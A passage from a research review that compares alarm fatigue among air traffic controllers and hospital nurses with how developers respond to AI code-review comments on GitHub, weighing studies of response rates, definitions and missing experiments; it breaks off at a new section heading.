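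Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert. The controllers were watching the traffic themselves, and false alerts can hardly make them neglect a danger they have already noticed. Developers have less of this protection, because if they had already noticed a fault in their own pull request, the AI reviewer would probably have had nothing to report.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most of the alerts it examined received no response from controllers, and that many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts for en-route traffic were nuisance alerts, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. These findings are compatible with those of Wickens and colleagues, because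 controllers can ignore most alerts and still respond to the true ones. A low response rate in code review could have the same explanation.

### The missing experiment on AI reviewers

Laboratory sessions are short and the stakes are low. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students did 50 minutes of trials for $9 an hour plus bonuses, and half of the trials included a failure. A developer may use an AI reviewer for months, encounter serious faults much less often, and have to repair the damage if one gets through. Short experiments cannot show whether people's response to alarms would keep falling, level off or recover over that time.

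The alarms also carried little information. Students heard the spoken word "one", which meant that the gauge might be out of range but didn't explain why. An AI reviewer usually gives a reason, which may let a developer dismiss a false comment at a glance. A persuasive but wrong reason could instead make the comment take longer to reject.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no clear example of an experiment that would settle the matter. One was for studies that varied an AI reviewer's accuracy and measured developers' responses, and the other was for cry-wolf effects with AI coding warnings. Such an experiment may still exist, since these were only two searches.

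*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) is a controlled study of explanations in which developers accepted or rejected an AI system's feedback on Python code. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire after developers had used the systems, so the study cannot show whether trust declines over weeks. They also caution that developers may judge feedback more carefully when a real project is at risk. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) examined whether programmers adopted AI-generated JavaScript, but the researchers varied whether the code contained explanatory comments.

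A direct test would give two groups of developers the same number of AI comments for several weeks, mostly correct for one group and mostly wrong for the other. Both groups would then receive the same correct comments. If the developers who had seen mostly wrong comments fixed fewer of the faults these comments pointed out, that would be a cry-wolf effect, and the number of comments could not explain it.

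## What recordings of hospital staff show

Recordings show that nurses take minutes to respond to most monitor alarms, or never go to the patient, but respond much sooner to alarms that need action. It is less clear whether earlier false or unimportant alarms cause the delay. One video study found a strong link, but a larger one by the same team found none. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these studies observed trained staff caring for real patients and using monitors they had long been exposed to, but the researchers could not control the alarms.

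### How many alarms sound and how many matter

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm from five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages on the screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

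Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The alarms they checked made up only about 3 percent of the audible alarms, and one patient with a weak electrical signal set off 5,725 of those checked. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80 percent of the rest were too, so that patient doesn't account for the high share. The share of false alarms was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and 97 percent for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

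Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be fatal, but guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, which left 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 of these, from six patients, lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The monitors gave 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in total.

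Unsuitable alarm limits added to the number of alarms. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, around the hospital's standard upper limit of 130. The patient set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message.

### Why published shares differ so much

*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 15.3 percent of alarms were false and another in which 43.6 percent were. The Joint Commission estimated that 85 to 99 percent of alarms needed no intervention. These figures can all be right, because researchers define, select and judge alarms differently.

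In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) avoided the words "true" and "false" because studies define them differently. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led, or should have led, staff to intervene or to consult a colleague at the bedside. Their results from a children's hospital show how much the definition matters.

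| Unit | Alarms about the patient's condition | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General ward | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |

Of the intensive-care alarms, 24 percent were false but 87 percent were nonactionable, so the rate a researcher reports depends on which measure they use. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95 percent were valid and 1 percent actionable.

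The share of valid alarms also depends on the setting and on which alarms are counted. In intensive care, 83 percent of oxygen alarms were valid, compared with only 24 percent on the ward, perhaps because the children there moved about more. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. About 85 percent were technical, such as those caused by a faulty sensor signal. The table above excludes technical alarms.

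How an alarm is classified depends on who judges it and with what information. The nurse scientists in San Francisco could examine seven electrical views of the heart, while the bedside screen showed two, so an alarm they judged false might have looked real to the nurse on duty. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. Any alarm that nurses ignored was therefore counted as irrelevant, so this definition can't be used to measure how often nurses ignore relevant alarms.

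### Two video studies in a children's hospital

In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They recorded 210 hours and 5,070 alarms, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. Alarms were classed as potentially critical by type alone, and most needed no action. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

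The researchers then grouped 647 of these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
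| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the noisiest group as in the quietest. On the ward, the median hardly differed, but the slowest responses took longer in the noisier groups. Nurses may have answered some alarms promptly and left others until they had time, but the pattern could look the same if they had stopped noticing some alarms.

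The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. Because the researchers counted earlier alarms by patient, the delay might also reflect good judgement. A nurse who has had 80 nonactionable alarms from one child has reason to expect the same of the next one. Bonafide and colleagues also cite a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues of adult orthopaedic patients, in which nurses responded more slowly to the quarter of patients with the most alarms. The same explanations could apply there.

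The team's second study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017, was large enough to adjust for several of these factors. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit for 551 hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, and a typical response time of 10.4 minutes.

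This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with response time. HealthExec reports that the researchers suggested chronic alarm fatigue from long-term exposure may matter more than recent exposure. They could not test this directly because they filmed each patient for only a few hours. The study also didn't include intensive care, where the earlier link had been strongest.

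### Other explanations for slow responses

Workload, rather than false alarms, could explain slow responses. In the 2017 study, nurses with one patient responded faster than those with more. Nurses also became slower with each hour of their shift, which could be due to tiredness, a backlog of work or the accumulated effect of alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review that draws on nurses' own accounts, also associates high workload with ignored alarms.

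In the Swedish emergency departments, the measure was how long it took somebody to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Johansson and colleagues estimated that the median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for severe alarms, and for about every five for less severe ones. If the relationship is linear, 250 extra alarms an hour would delay severe alarms by two seconds and less severe ones by about 50. This looks more like staff prioritizing under pressure than becoming less responsive to alarms in general. However, more staff were on duty when there were more alarms, which may have hidden some of the effect of overload.

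Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster in the 2017 study. They had heard fewer alarms over their careers, so this fits chronic alarm fatigue, but they may also have been less able to tell which alarms could wait. Nurses also responded faster when no family member was with the child. They may have expected relatives to call for help if something was wrong. However, in the survey by Joshi and colleagues, a significant number of nurses said they responded faster when parents were present.

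Nurses in the 2017 study were quickest to answer alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster if they had already responded to an alarm from the same patient, which suggests that their expectations depended partly on the individual child.

Joshi and colleagues found similar selectivity in a Dutch intensive-care unit for newborns. They monitored the rooms of 10 premature infants for 2,369 hours, using cameras that photographed the doorway every five seconds. The equipment gave 5,967 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse entered within 90 seconds only 26 percent of the time, but most alarms stopped long before that. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and the median slow-heart-rate alarm lasted six seconds.

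The odds that a nurse would come rose by about 15 percent for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds were about one and a half times as high for slow-heart alarms and about a third as high for ventilator alarms. Nurses also responded faster to clinically unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. Simple habituation to the sound would do little to explain why their responses depended on the infant's condition.

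Nurses can also assess an alarm without going to the patient. In the Dutch unit, critical alarms reached nurses' handheld devices and appeared on displays outside the room. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) describes 61 patient-hours of direct observation with nine nurses. The nurses decided not to respond to 67 percent of the alarms they heard from outside the room, most often because something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already being with the patient.

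### Were true alarms missed or only answered late?

A 10-minute delay is harmless if a sensor has slipped but could be fatal in an emergency. In the 2017 study, nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the delays did not endanger any of the 100 children. CHOP Research Institute takes the quick responses as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important.

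This is the best evidence against a cry-wolf effect in hospitals, but it comes from at most 50 alarms. If nurses missed 6 percent of actionable alarms, a sample of 50 would still show no misses about one time in 20.

The definition of "actionable" may also make nurses' responses to actionable alarms look faster. In the 2015 study, an alarm could qualify because it led to an intervention. A nurse who arrived while the child still needed help would intervene, so the alarm would count as actionable. If the nurse arrived after the child had recovered, reviewers might class the same alarm as nonactionable. Alarms that should have led to action also qualified, which reduces this bias but relies on the judgment of people reviewing a video. The 2017 result would have the same problem if the team used the same definition.

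The other recordings add little on this point because Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones, and Joshi and colleagues did not independently judge whether each alarm needed action.

Individual cases show that staff sometimes miss true alarms, with fatal results. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. The federal agency that investigated took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which it said had contributed to the death. But a single case can't show whether the same staff would have noticed the alarms on a quieter unit.

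### Whether fewer alarms improve response

In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested whether removing nonactionable alarms would help people respond to the rest. They used a hospital simulator with 30 participants, 20 of them nursing assistants. One group had 18 alarms, eight of them actionable. The other had 11, because the researchers had removed seven nonactionable ones. The first group answered 68.9 percent of its alarms, while the second answered 86.7 percent and reported a lower workload.

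On average, people in the first group answered about 12 alarms and those in the second answered nine or 10. Each condition had only eight actionable alarms, so both groups could have answered all of them, and the result doesn't show that the second group caught more. The researchers also changed the number of alarms and their precision together, so we can't separate the effects of overload and distrust.

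Results from real intensive-care units are mixed. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that the share of false alarms fell from 79.5 to 48.9 percent after nurses received training. The share of effective responses rose only from 38.9 to 46.9 percent. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. The training may have improved these responses directly, so even the small rise may not be due to fewer false alarms.

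In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observed two Israeli units before and after nurses gained the authority to set alarm limits. They counted any visible reaction as a response, including a glance at the monitor. In the children's unit, the response rate for monitor alarms rose from 65 to 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the adult unit, the rate stayed at 50 percent according to the abstract, but the detailed results show a statistically significant fall from 64 to 45 percent.

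Response rates also did not follow the number of alarms in the way alarm fatigue would predict. In the adult unit, observers recorded about 23 alarms per half-hour session before the change and 11 after it, yet the response rate fell. In the children's unit, alarms rose from 13 to 20 per session and the response rate held steady. Fewer alarms therefore do not always bring a higher response rate, but these counts are not strong evidence against alarm fatigue, because they include alarms from other equipment and come from only 43 sessions, with about a year and a half between those before the change and those after it.

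Nurses can also respond faster when alarms repeat almost as often as before. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive-care unit for 15 days. Average response times fell by 15 to 23 percent, depending on the alarm's priority, while the average number of repeated alarms fell by only about one and a half. Response times in the comparison units barely changed.

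This was not a randomised trial, and charge nurses sometimes reminded staff to use the checklist. For medium-priority alarms, the average response time was 56.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 24.6 both before and after. The researchers observed the units on two separate occasions, and real response times are unlikely to produce figures that match to the last reported digit.

Other projects have reduced alarms without showing that nurses responded better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of nine studies, includes one in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15 percent cut nonactionable alarms by 43 percent without compromising safety. Several of the other studies reported alarm counts, staff skills or alarm fatigue rather than how nurses responded to real emergencies. Reducing alarms may not relieve alarm fatigue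 either. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded that new default settings and staff training were not enough to improve it in one unit.

### How strong the hospital evidence is

There is strong evidence that most monitor alarms are nonactionable and that nurses don't go to the patient for many of them. The evidence on whether nonactionable alarms cause slow responses is weak. The clearest link came from a study that could not adjust for workload, and the larger study, which adjusted for more factors, did not find it. There is very little evidence on whether nonactionable alarms make nurses miss emergencies they would otherwise have caught. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) also notes a lack of evidence on how closely alarm load and alarm fatigue are related, and disagreement about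 how to measure alarm fatigue.

A better test would randomly assign some units to quieter monitors and measure how quickly nurses responded to emergencies. Independent reviewers would identify the emergencies without knowing the response times. The test would have to be large because emergencies are rare. At the rate in the 2017 study, recording 500 actionable alarms would take about 5,500 hours of video.

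## How developers respond to AI comments in public code repositories

Developers in public code repositories act on AI comments much less often than on human ones. The size of the gap depends on the measure, and published response rates for AI comments range from under 1 percent to over 70 percent. The studies behind these rates are far larger than the hospital recordings because GitHub stores the comments, replies and edits on every public pull request. But none of them tracked individual developers' past experiences, so they can't show whether earlier false comments caused the low response.

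### Comments followed by a code change

Sun and colleagues checked whether developers made the changes that comments proposed. Only four of their 16 tools had posted enough comments for this analysis. They kept English comments that opened a thread on merged pull requests, which left 4,486 AI comments from 51 projects. For comparison, they collected 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods.

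A language model first judged whether each comment made a specific, actionable point. For each comment that did, a second model compared the reviewed file with the merged version to check whether the author had addressed at least one such point. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models distinguished addressed comments from the rest with about 92 percent accuracy.

| Source of comments | What each comment covers | Comments | Addressed |
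|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | Whole file | 773 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole file | 2,831 | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Block of changed lines | 169 | 6.5% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | Block of changed lines | 713 | 19.2% |
| Human reviewers | Chosen lines | 1,166 | 60.0% |

Overall, developers addressed about 6 percent of the AI comments. The paper's discussion describes these figures as shares of "valid" comments, but the totals include vague comments and code summaries. Without those, the rates are about 9 percent for AI reviewers and 79 percent for human reviewers, so vague comments and summaries don't explain the gap.

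The gap is a poor measure of distrust, though, because most of the tools comment on every change, whether or not it needs one, while a human reviewer who sees nothing wrong can write nothing. Nobody edited the file again before the merge after 87 percent of the tools' comments on whole files, compared with 8 percent of human comments.

All four tools also ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which are far weaker than those of 2026. Developers addressed 5.5 percent of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments when it used a GPT-3.5 model and 16.4 percent when it used a GPT-4 model. This fits the claim that noisier feedback makes developers respond less, but the rate would also rise if developers always acted on good comments and never on bad ones, and the GPT-4 model wrote a larger share of good ones.

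Zhong and colleagues studied more recent tools. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025, each about a particular block of changed code. AI reviewers started 155,397 of them. When an AI reviewer commented on human-written code, 24.5 percent of conversations led to a related change without further exchange, compared with 47.6 percent when the reviewer was human. The human rate was about twice the AI rate, compared with 10 times in the older sample. The two studies define a response similarly, so better tools probably account for some of the difference between their results.

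Between 85 and 87 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment, with no reply. More than a quarter of these must still have led to a change, since 24.5 percent of all conversations led to one without any further exchange. A reply was not a better sign of acceptance, possibly because people reply mostly when they disagree. Once a person had answered the AI reviewer, 19.1 percent of conversations ended there with a related change, and after one more exchange only 7.2 percent did.

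### Suggested edits that authors adopt

Zhong and colleagues found 88,011 suggested edits attached to AI comments and 25,673 attached to human comments. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the AI edits and 56.5 percent of the human ones.

A suggested edit counted as adopted only if a later commit changed the exact line in question, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived until the merge. Suppose an AI reviewer points out that a function fails on an empty list and suggests raising an error. The developer agrees, but fixes the fault by checking for empty lists in the code that calls the function. The suggestion doesn't count as adopted, because the line it concerned never changed.

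Such cases seem to be common. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI edits that received a response but were not adopted. In 24.0 percent of them, the developer had used a different fix. In another 11.2 percent, the developer claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching commit.

The adoption rate also covers some tools much better than others, because it counts only edits attached to comments. In a sample of comments from Cursor, an AI coding tool, 86.4 percent described a weakness without proposing an improvement, so the rate misses any changes developers made in response to them.

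### Threads marked as resolved

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They studied comments by three AI reviewers, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, in 341 popular Python projects. A comment counted as "useful" if a person had marked its thread as resolved or a developer had replied that the problem was fixed. After excluding threads that only an AI agent had resolved, they classed 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71 percent) as useful.

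Almost all of these comments qualified because they were marked as resolved. The paper's totals imply that only 78 qualified through a reply. The paper gives December 2023 as the latest date for the pull requests it analysed. This is probably a mistake, since it also describes selecting projects active after December 2024 so that all the tools could appear.

Since 2018, GitHub has allowed only a pull request's author and people with write access to the project to mark a thread as resolved (*Update conversation resolution permissions*). An author may resolve a thread because they disagree with the comment, or just to tidy the page.

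Some projects require developers to resolve every comment thread before merging, using a merge gate that GitHub introduced in *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations (beta)* (2021). GitHub reported in the same announcement that developers left half of all review conversations unresolved before merging, at a time when nearly all reviewers were human. A project that turns on the gate can push its resolution rate close to 100 percent without anyone reading comments more carefully. Cynthia and colleagues did not separate projects that used the gate from those that didn't.

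Counting every unresolved thread as a rejected comment would understate acceptance. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, 1,056 had received a reply, and the researchers read a sample of 470 of these discussions. In 114 of them, or 24 percent, the developer had accepted the comment but had not marked the thread as resolved.

### How 16.6 percent and 71 percent can both be right

The adoption rate is the share of suggested edits that developers use, and the resolution rate is the share of comment threads they mark as resolved, so the same behaviour can produce very different figures. Suppose an AI reviewer posts 100 comments and attaches an edit to 60 of them. Developers use 10 of the edits more or less as written, so the adoption rate is about 17 percent. They address another 15 comments with their own changes, which brings the number that led to a code change to 25, and decide that 46 more need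 no change. If they mark all 71 threads as resolved and leave the other 29 open, the resolution rate is 71 percent.

In this example, the developers considered at least 71 comments. But the figures would be the same if they had closed 46 of the threads unread to merge their code, so developers may ignore most comments even when the resolution rate is high, and we can't conclude that they do from a low adoption rate.

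| Measure | Comments included | What counts as a response | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed (Sun and colleagues) | English comments on merged pull requests | A later change to the file deals with at least one point | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Related change (Zhong and colleagues) | All conversations about human-written code | A change that answers the comment reaches the merged code without further exchange | 24.5% | 47.6% |
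| Adoption (Zhong and colleagues) | Only comments with an attached edit | The same line moves closer to the suggestion and stays that way in the merged code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Usefulness (Cynthia and colleagues) | All comments by three AI reviewers, except threads resolved only by AI | A person marks the thread as resolved or says the problem is fixed | 71% | Not measured |

The two studies are most comparable on comments with an attached edit. Cynthia and colleagues classed 75.5 percent of these comments as useful, while developers in the sample collected by Zhong and colleagues adopted 16.6 percent of such edits. Differences in the projects and the mix of tools may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that developers probably often resolve a thread without using the attached edit.

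None of these measures establishes that a fault has been fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that accepts a quantity of −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. A developer first reformats the line, which doesn't fix the fault, and then blocks negative numbers but not zero. A third version blocks both, but a later edit to another function lets zero back in. Somebody could mark the thread as resolved at any of these stages, but the code is correct only at the third.

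Alenezi also simulated such histories for 441 review comments. A rule that counted a problem as fixed once the commented lines changed was wrong in 73 percent of the cases where the problem remained. That figure is a poor estimate of the rate in real projects, because the simulation deliberately included many cosmetic edits and relapses.

### Why developers turn comments down

When developers explain why they rejected an AI comment, they mostly say either that it was wrong or that they had written the code that way on purpose. The largest collection of such explanations is in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the AI reviewer CodeRabbit in 239 projects. Developers replied to 31,073 of its 332,693 comments. A language model classed 36.4 percent of the replies as accepting the comment, 7.3 percent as starting a discussion with colleagues and 56.3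 percent as rejecting it. The true share of rejections may be lower, because the model had to count any reply as a rejection if it neither agreed nor called in another person, even if the developer had only asked the tool a question.

| What the developer said | Zhong and colleagues: 383 unadopted edits | Cynthia and colleagues: 470 unresolved threads | Lin and colleagues: 17,500 rejected comments |
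|---|---|---|---|
| The comment was wrong | 28.7% | 14.3% | 43.3% |
| The code was intentional, or a matter of preference | 10.2% | 23.8% | 42.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| The developer accepted the point or fixed it another way | 35.2% | 24.3% | Excluded |

(The remaining replies gave other reasons, such as leaving the change for later.)

A wrong comment is equivalent to a false alarm. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep loading new results forever, and the developer replied that the server decides when there are no more pages. Lin and colleagues attribute 43 percent of the false positives to a poor understanding of the wider system, as in this example, and another 43 percent to a misreading of the code under review.

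A comment on an intentional choice is closer to a true alarm that calls for no action. Another developer got a CodeRabbit comment saying to add error handling to a new function, and replied that none was intended at the prototype stage. The comment was accurate, since the function lacked error handling, but it was no use to that developer at that time. Making an AI reviewer more accurate would not prevent comments like this one unless the tool also had information about the team's plans.

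The boundary between intentional design and false comments is blurred. Cynthia and colleagues classify replies such as "this is the expected behaviour" as intentional design, but a comment that reports correct behaviour as a fault could equally count as false. This may be one reason the share of wrong comments varies so much between the studies.

Experienced developers more often defended the design, perhaps because they know more reasons for leaving the code alone. Cynthia and colleagues compared each project's core developers, the most active fifth, with the rest. Core developers called the design intentional in 29 percent of their replies in the sample, compared with 17 percent for other developers. They called the suggestion wrong less often, in 11 percent of replies compared with 19 percent.

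Sun and colleagues found only 50 replies to comments that developers had not addressed, and in 64 percent of them the developer defended the existing code. In one thread, an experienced developer twice rejected a proposed test, the second time because rounding would make it fail. The AI reviewer then proposed a version that allowed for rounding, and the developer added it, so the developer was probably still considering the tool's comments after rejecting two of them.

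These explanations show that some developers read AI comments and judge them on their merits. But developers replied to only about 9 percent of the comments in the CodeRabbit study and 7 percent of the unresolved ones in the Python projects, and those who had stopped reading the comments would have left no replies to analyse.

### Which comments get a response

Replacement code is the feature most consistently linked with a response. In the Python projects, people resolved 75.5 percent of the comments with an attached edit and 64.6 percent of those without one. The difference was larger for comments on how the code functions (74 versus 61 percent) than for those on its style, structure or documentation (76 versus 67 percent). Using a stricter measure, Sun and colleagues similarly found that developers addressed 23 percent of specific AI comments that were more than half code, and 4 percent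 of those with no code.

The response rule offers a simple explanation. A ready-to-use edit reduces the effort of acting on a comment, so acting becomes worthwhile at a lower precision. Tools may also attach edits mainly to problems that are easy to fix, in which case the edit itself might make little difference.

Comments that Cynthia and colleagues classed as useful differed little from the rest in length and clarity. Useful comments averaged 617 characters and the rest averaged 807, but a few very long comments inflate these averages, and the medians were 356 and 405. The researchers called the effect size negligible. A language model also scored each comment from 1 to 10 for clarity and relevance, and the median scores were the same for both groups. Useful comments were slightly more concise.

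Comments with no explanation had the highest rate, at 84 percent. However, there were only 653 of them, and most concerned documentation, layout or names, where the reason is usually obvious, so the high rate is not good evidence that AI reviewers should stop giving reasons.

Even together, these features predict very little. Cynthia and colleagues combined them in a statistical model. Given one useful comment and one that developers had not accepted, it would pick the useful one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sun and colleagues also included features of the project and of the author. Their model for AI comments was right 91.7 percent of the time, but authors had left 90.8 percent of those comments unaddressed, so always predicting "not addressed" would have been nearly as accurate.

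Some factor missing from these models must therefore matter more. The obvious candidate is whether the comment was correct, which neither study recorded. Another is the tool's reputation with the developer. It may also matter whether anyone requested the review, since developers addressed more of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments when it posted them on request.

### Do developers discount all AI comments alike?

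Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.7 percent of the AI edits that addressed defects and 16.8 percent of those that improved clarity, style or structure. There were more than 30,000 edits of each kind, so the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance. Defects normally matter more than style, so one might expect developers who were paying attention to adopt more of the edits that fix them. Developers who had given up on an AI reviewer would presumably treat both kinds alike, which is consistent with these rates.

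Yet authors also adopted human reviewers' suggested edits at similar rates for defects (53.7 percent) and improvements (59.2 percent). They were clearly not ignoring human reviewers, since they adopted more than half of these edits. Similar rates for serious and minor suggestions are therefore weak evidence that people have stopped reading the comments.

Poor suggestions of both kinds would explain the AI figures equally well. An adoption rate depends on how many edits the author considers and how many of those the author accepts. If authors consider a third of the edits and accept half of those, the rate is 1/3 × 1/2, or 16.7 percent. If they consider every edit and accept only the one in six worth having, the rate is the same. Authors miss good suggestions only in the first case, which is the one the cry-wolf claim predicts.

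In their replies to CodeRabbit, developers rejected 56.2 percent of the comments about function and 56.7 percent of those about style, structure and documentation, but for different reasons. They rejected 35.1 percent of the comments about function as invalid and 21.1 percent because they conflicted with the developers' own practice or preference. For the other comments, the figures were 25.1 and 31.6 percent. The developers had evidently considered what each comment said, so similar rejection rates do not necessarily mean that developers discount all comments alike.

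Developers adopted roughly 17 in every 100 AI edits, both for defects and for improvements. If edits for defects are wrong more often, this equal adoption could even mean that developers favour them. If the shares of invalid comments from the CodeRabbit study applied to the edits that Zhong and colleagues collected, about 65 in every 100 edits for defects would be valid, and about 75 in every 100 for improvements. The adopted edits would then equal 26 percent of the valid edits for defects and 22 percent of the valid improvements. This calculation is rough because the two samples differ and developers can be wrong about what is invalid.

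Developers also respond differently to different kinds of comment. They adopted only 7.6 percent of AI edits concerning tests and 6.5 percent of those concerning effects on the wider system, although there were fewer than 1,000 of each. In the Python projects, people resolved about 67 percent of the comments on function and 74 percent of those on style and structure. Some of these differences may reflect how much work a fix takes rather than how much the problem matters.

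### What past exposure would add

Testing for a cry-wolf effect requires knowing how many false comments each developer had already seen from the same tool and how that developer then responded to correct ones. None of the three main studies has either piece of information. They treat each comment as a separate case and combine comments from thousands of developers, whose previous experience with AI review may have varied widely.

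These studies also include no independent check of which comments were correct. Sun and colleagues call a comment valid if it is specific enough to act on, even if it is wrong. Cynthia and colleagues define a useful comment by the developer's response to it, so a correct warning that everyone ignored counts as not useful. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how many useful warnings developers miss.

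Developers' experience in a project is the nearest substitute for exposure. Sun and colleagues found that developers with up to 30 earlier commits in a project addressed 16.1 percent of specific AI comments, while those with more than about 1,000 addressed 3.3 percent. This resembles the hospital finding that nurses in their first year answered alarms faster. The share of human comments addressed also fell with experience, from 80 to 61 percent, but the 61 percent figure is based on only 28 comments.

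Fatigue is only one possible reason for this decline. Experienced developers probably make fewer mistakes, which lowers the tool's precision on their code. They also know more about which oddities in the code are deliberate. And developers with long experience in a project may still be new to its AI reviewer if it was added recently.

Records of how much a project uses AI review are slightly better evidence about fatigue. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) tracked the monthly share of pull requests that AI reviewers commented on in 207 projects. This measures how much AI feedback a team received, but not who read it or how much of it was false. Lin and colleagues also followed CodeRabbit month by month, and found that the share of replies accepting its comments rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. Growing fatigue would be expected to lower that share,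 but the rise doesn't rule out fatigue, because the tool was also improving and people who had stopped reading its comments would not have replied.

A better design would compare the same people at different times. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on the code. These people were reviewing AI-written code rather than responding to AI comments, so the result is not direct evidence about AI reviewers. But researchers could use public records in the same way to track each developer's responses to an AI reviewer from the first comment onwards.

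Researchers would still need to know which comments were false, and GitHub has begun to collect data that could help. Since August 2026, a person who resolves a Copilot comment can give the reason as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). The number of comments a developer had marked "Incorrect" would be a rough measure of exposure to false ones, but it would miss comments the developer never opened or never resolved. A developer who was tired of the tool might also mark correct comments as incorrect, so researchers could not use the label to determine which later comments deserved a response.

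To test whether false alarms lead developers to ignore later correct comments, independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of those later comments without knowing how the developer had responded. Bug reports could supply further cases. If an AI reviewer had pointed out a fault that was discovered after a merge, the comment was correct and the developer had failed to act on it. Researchers could then check whether the same developers missed more of these warnings after a run of false comments than after a run of correct ones.

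## Whether noisy comments lead to abandoned pull requests

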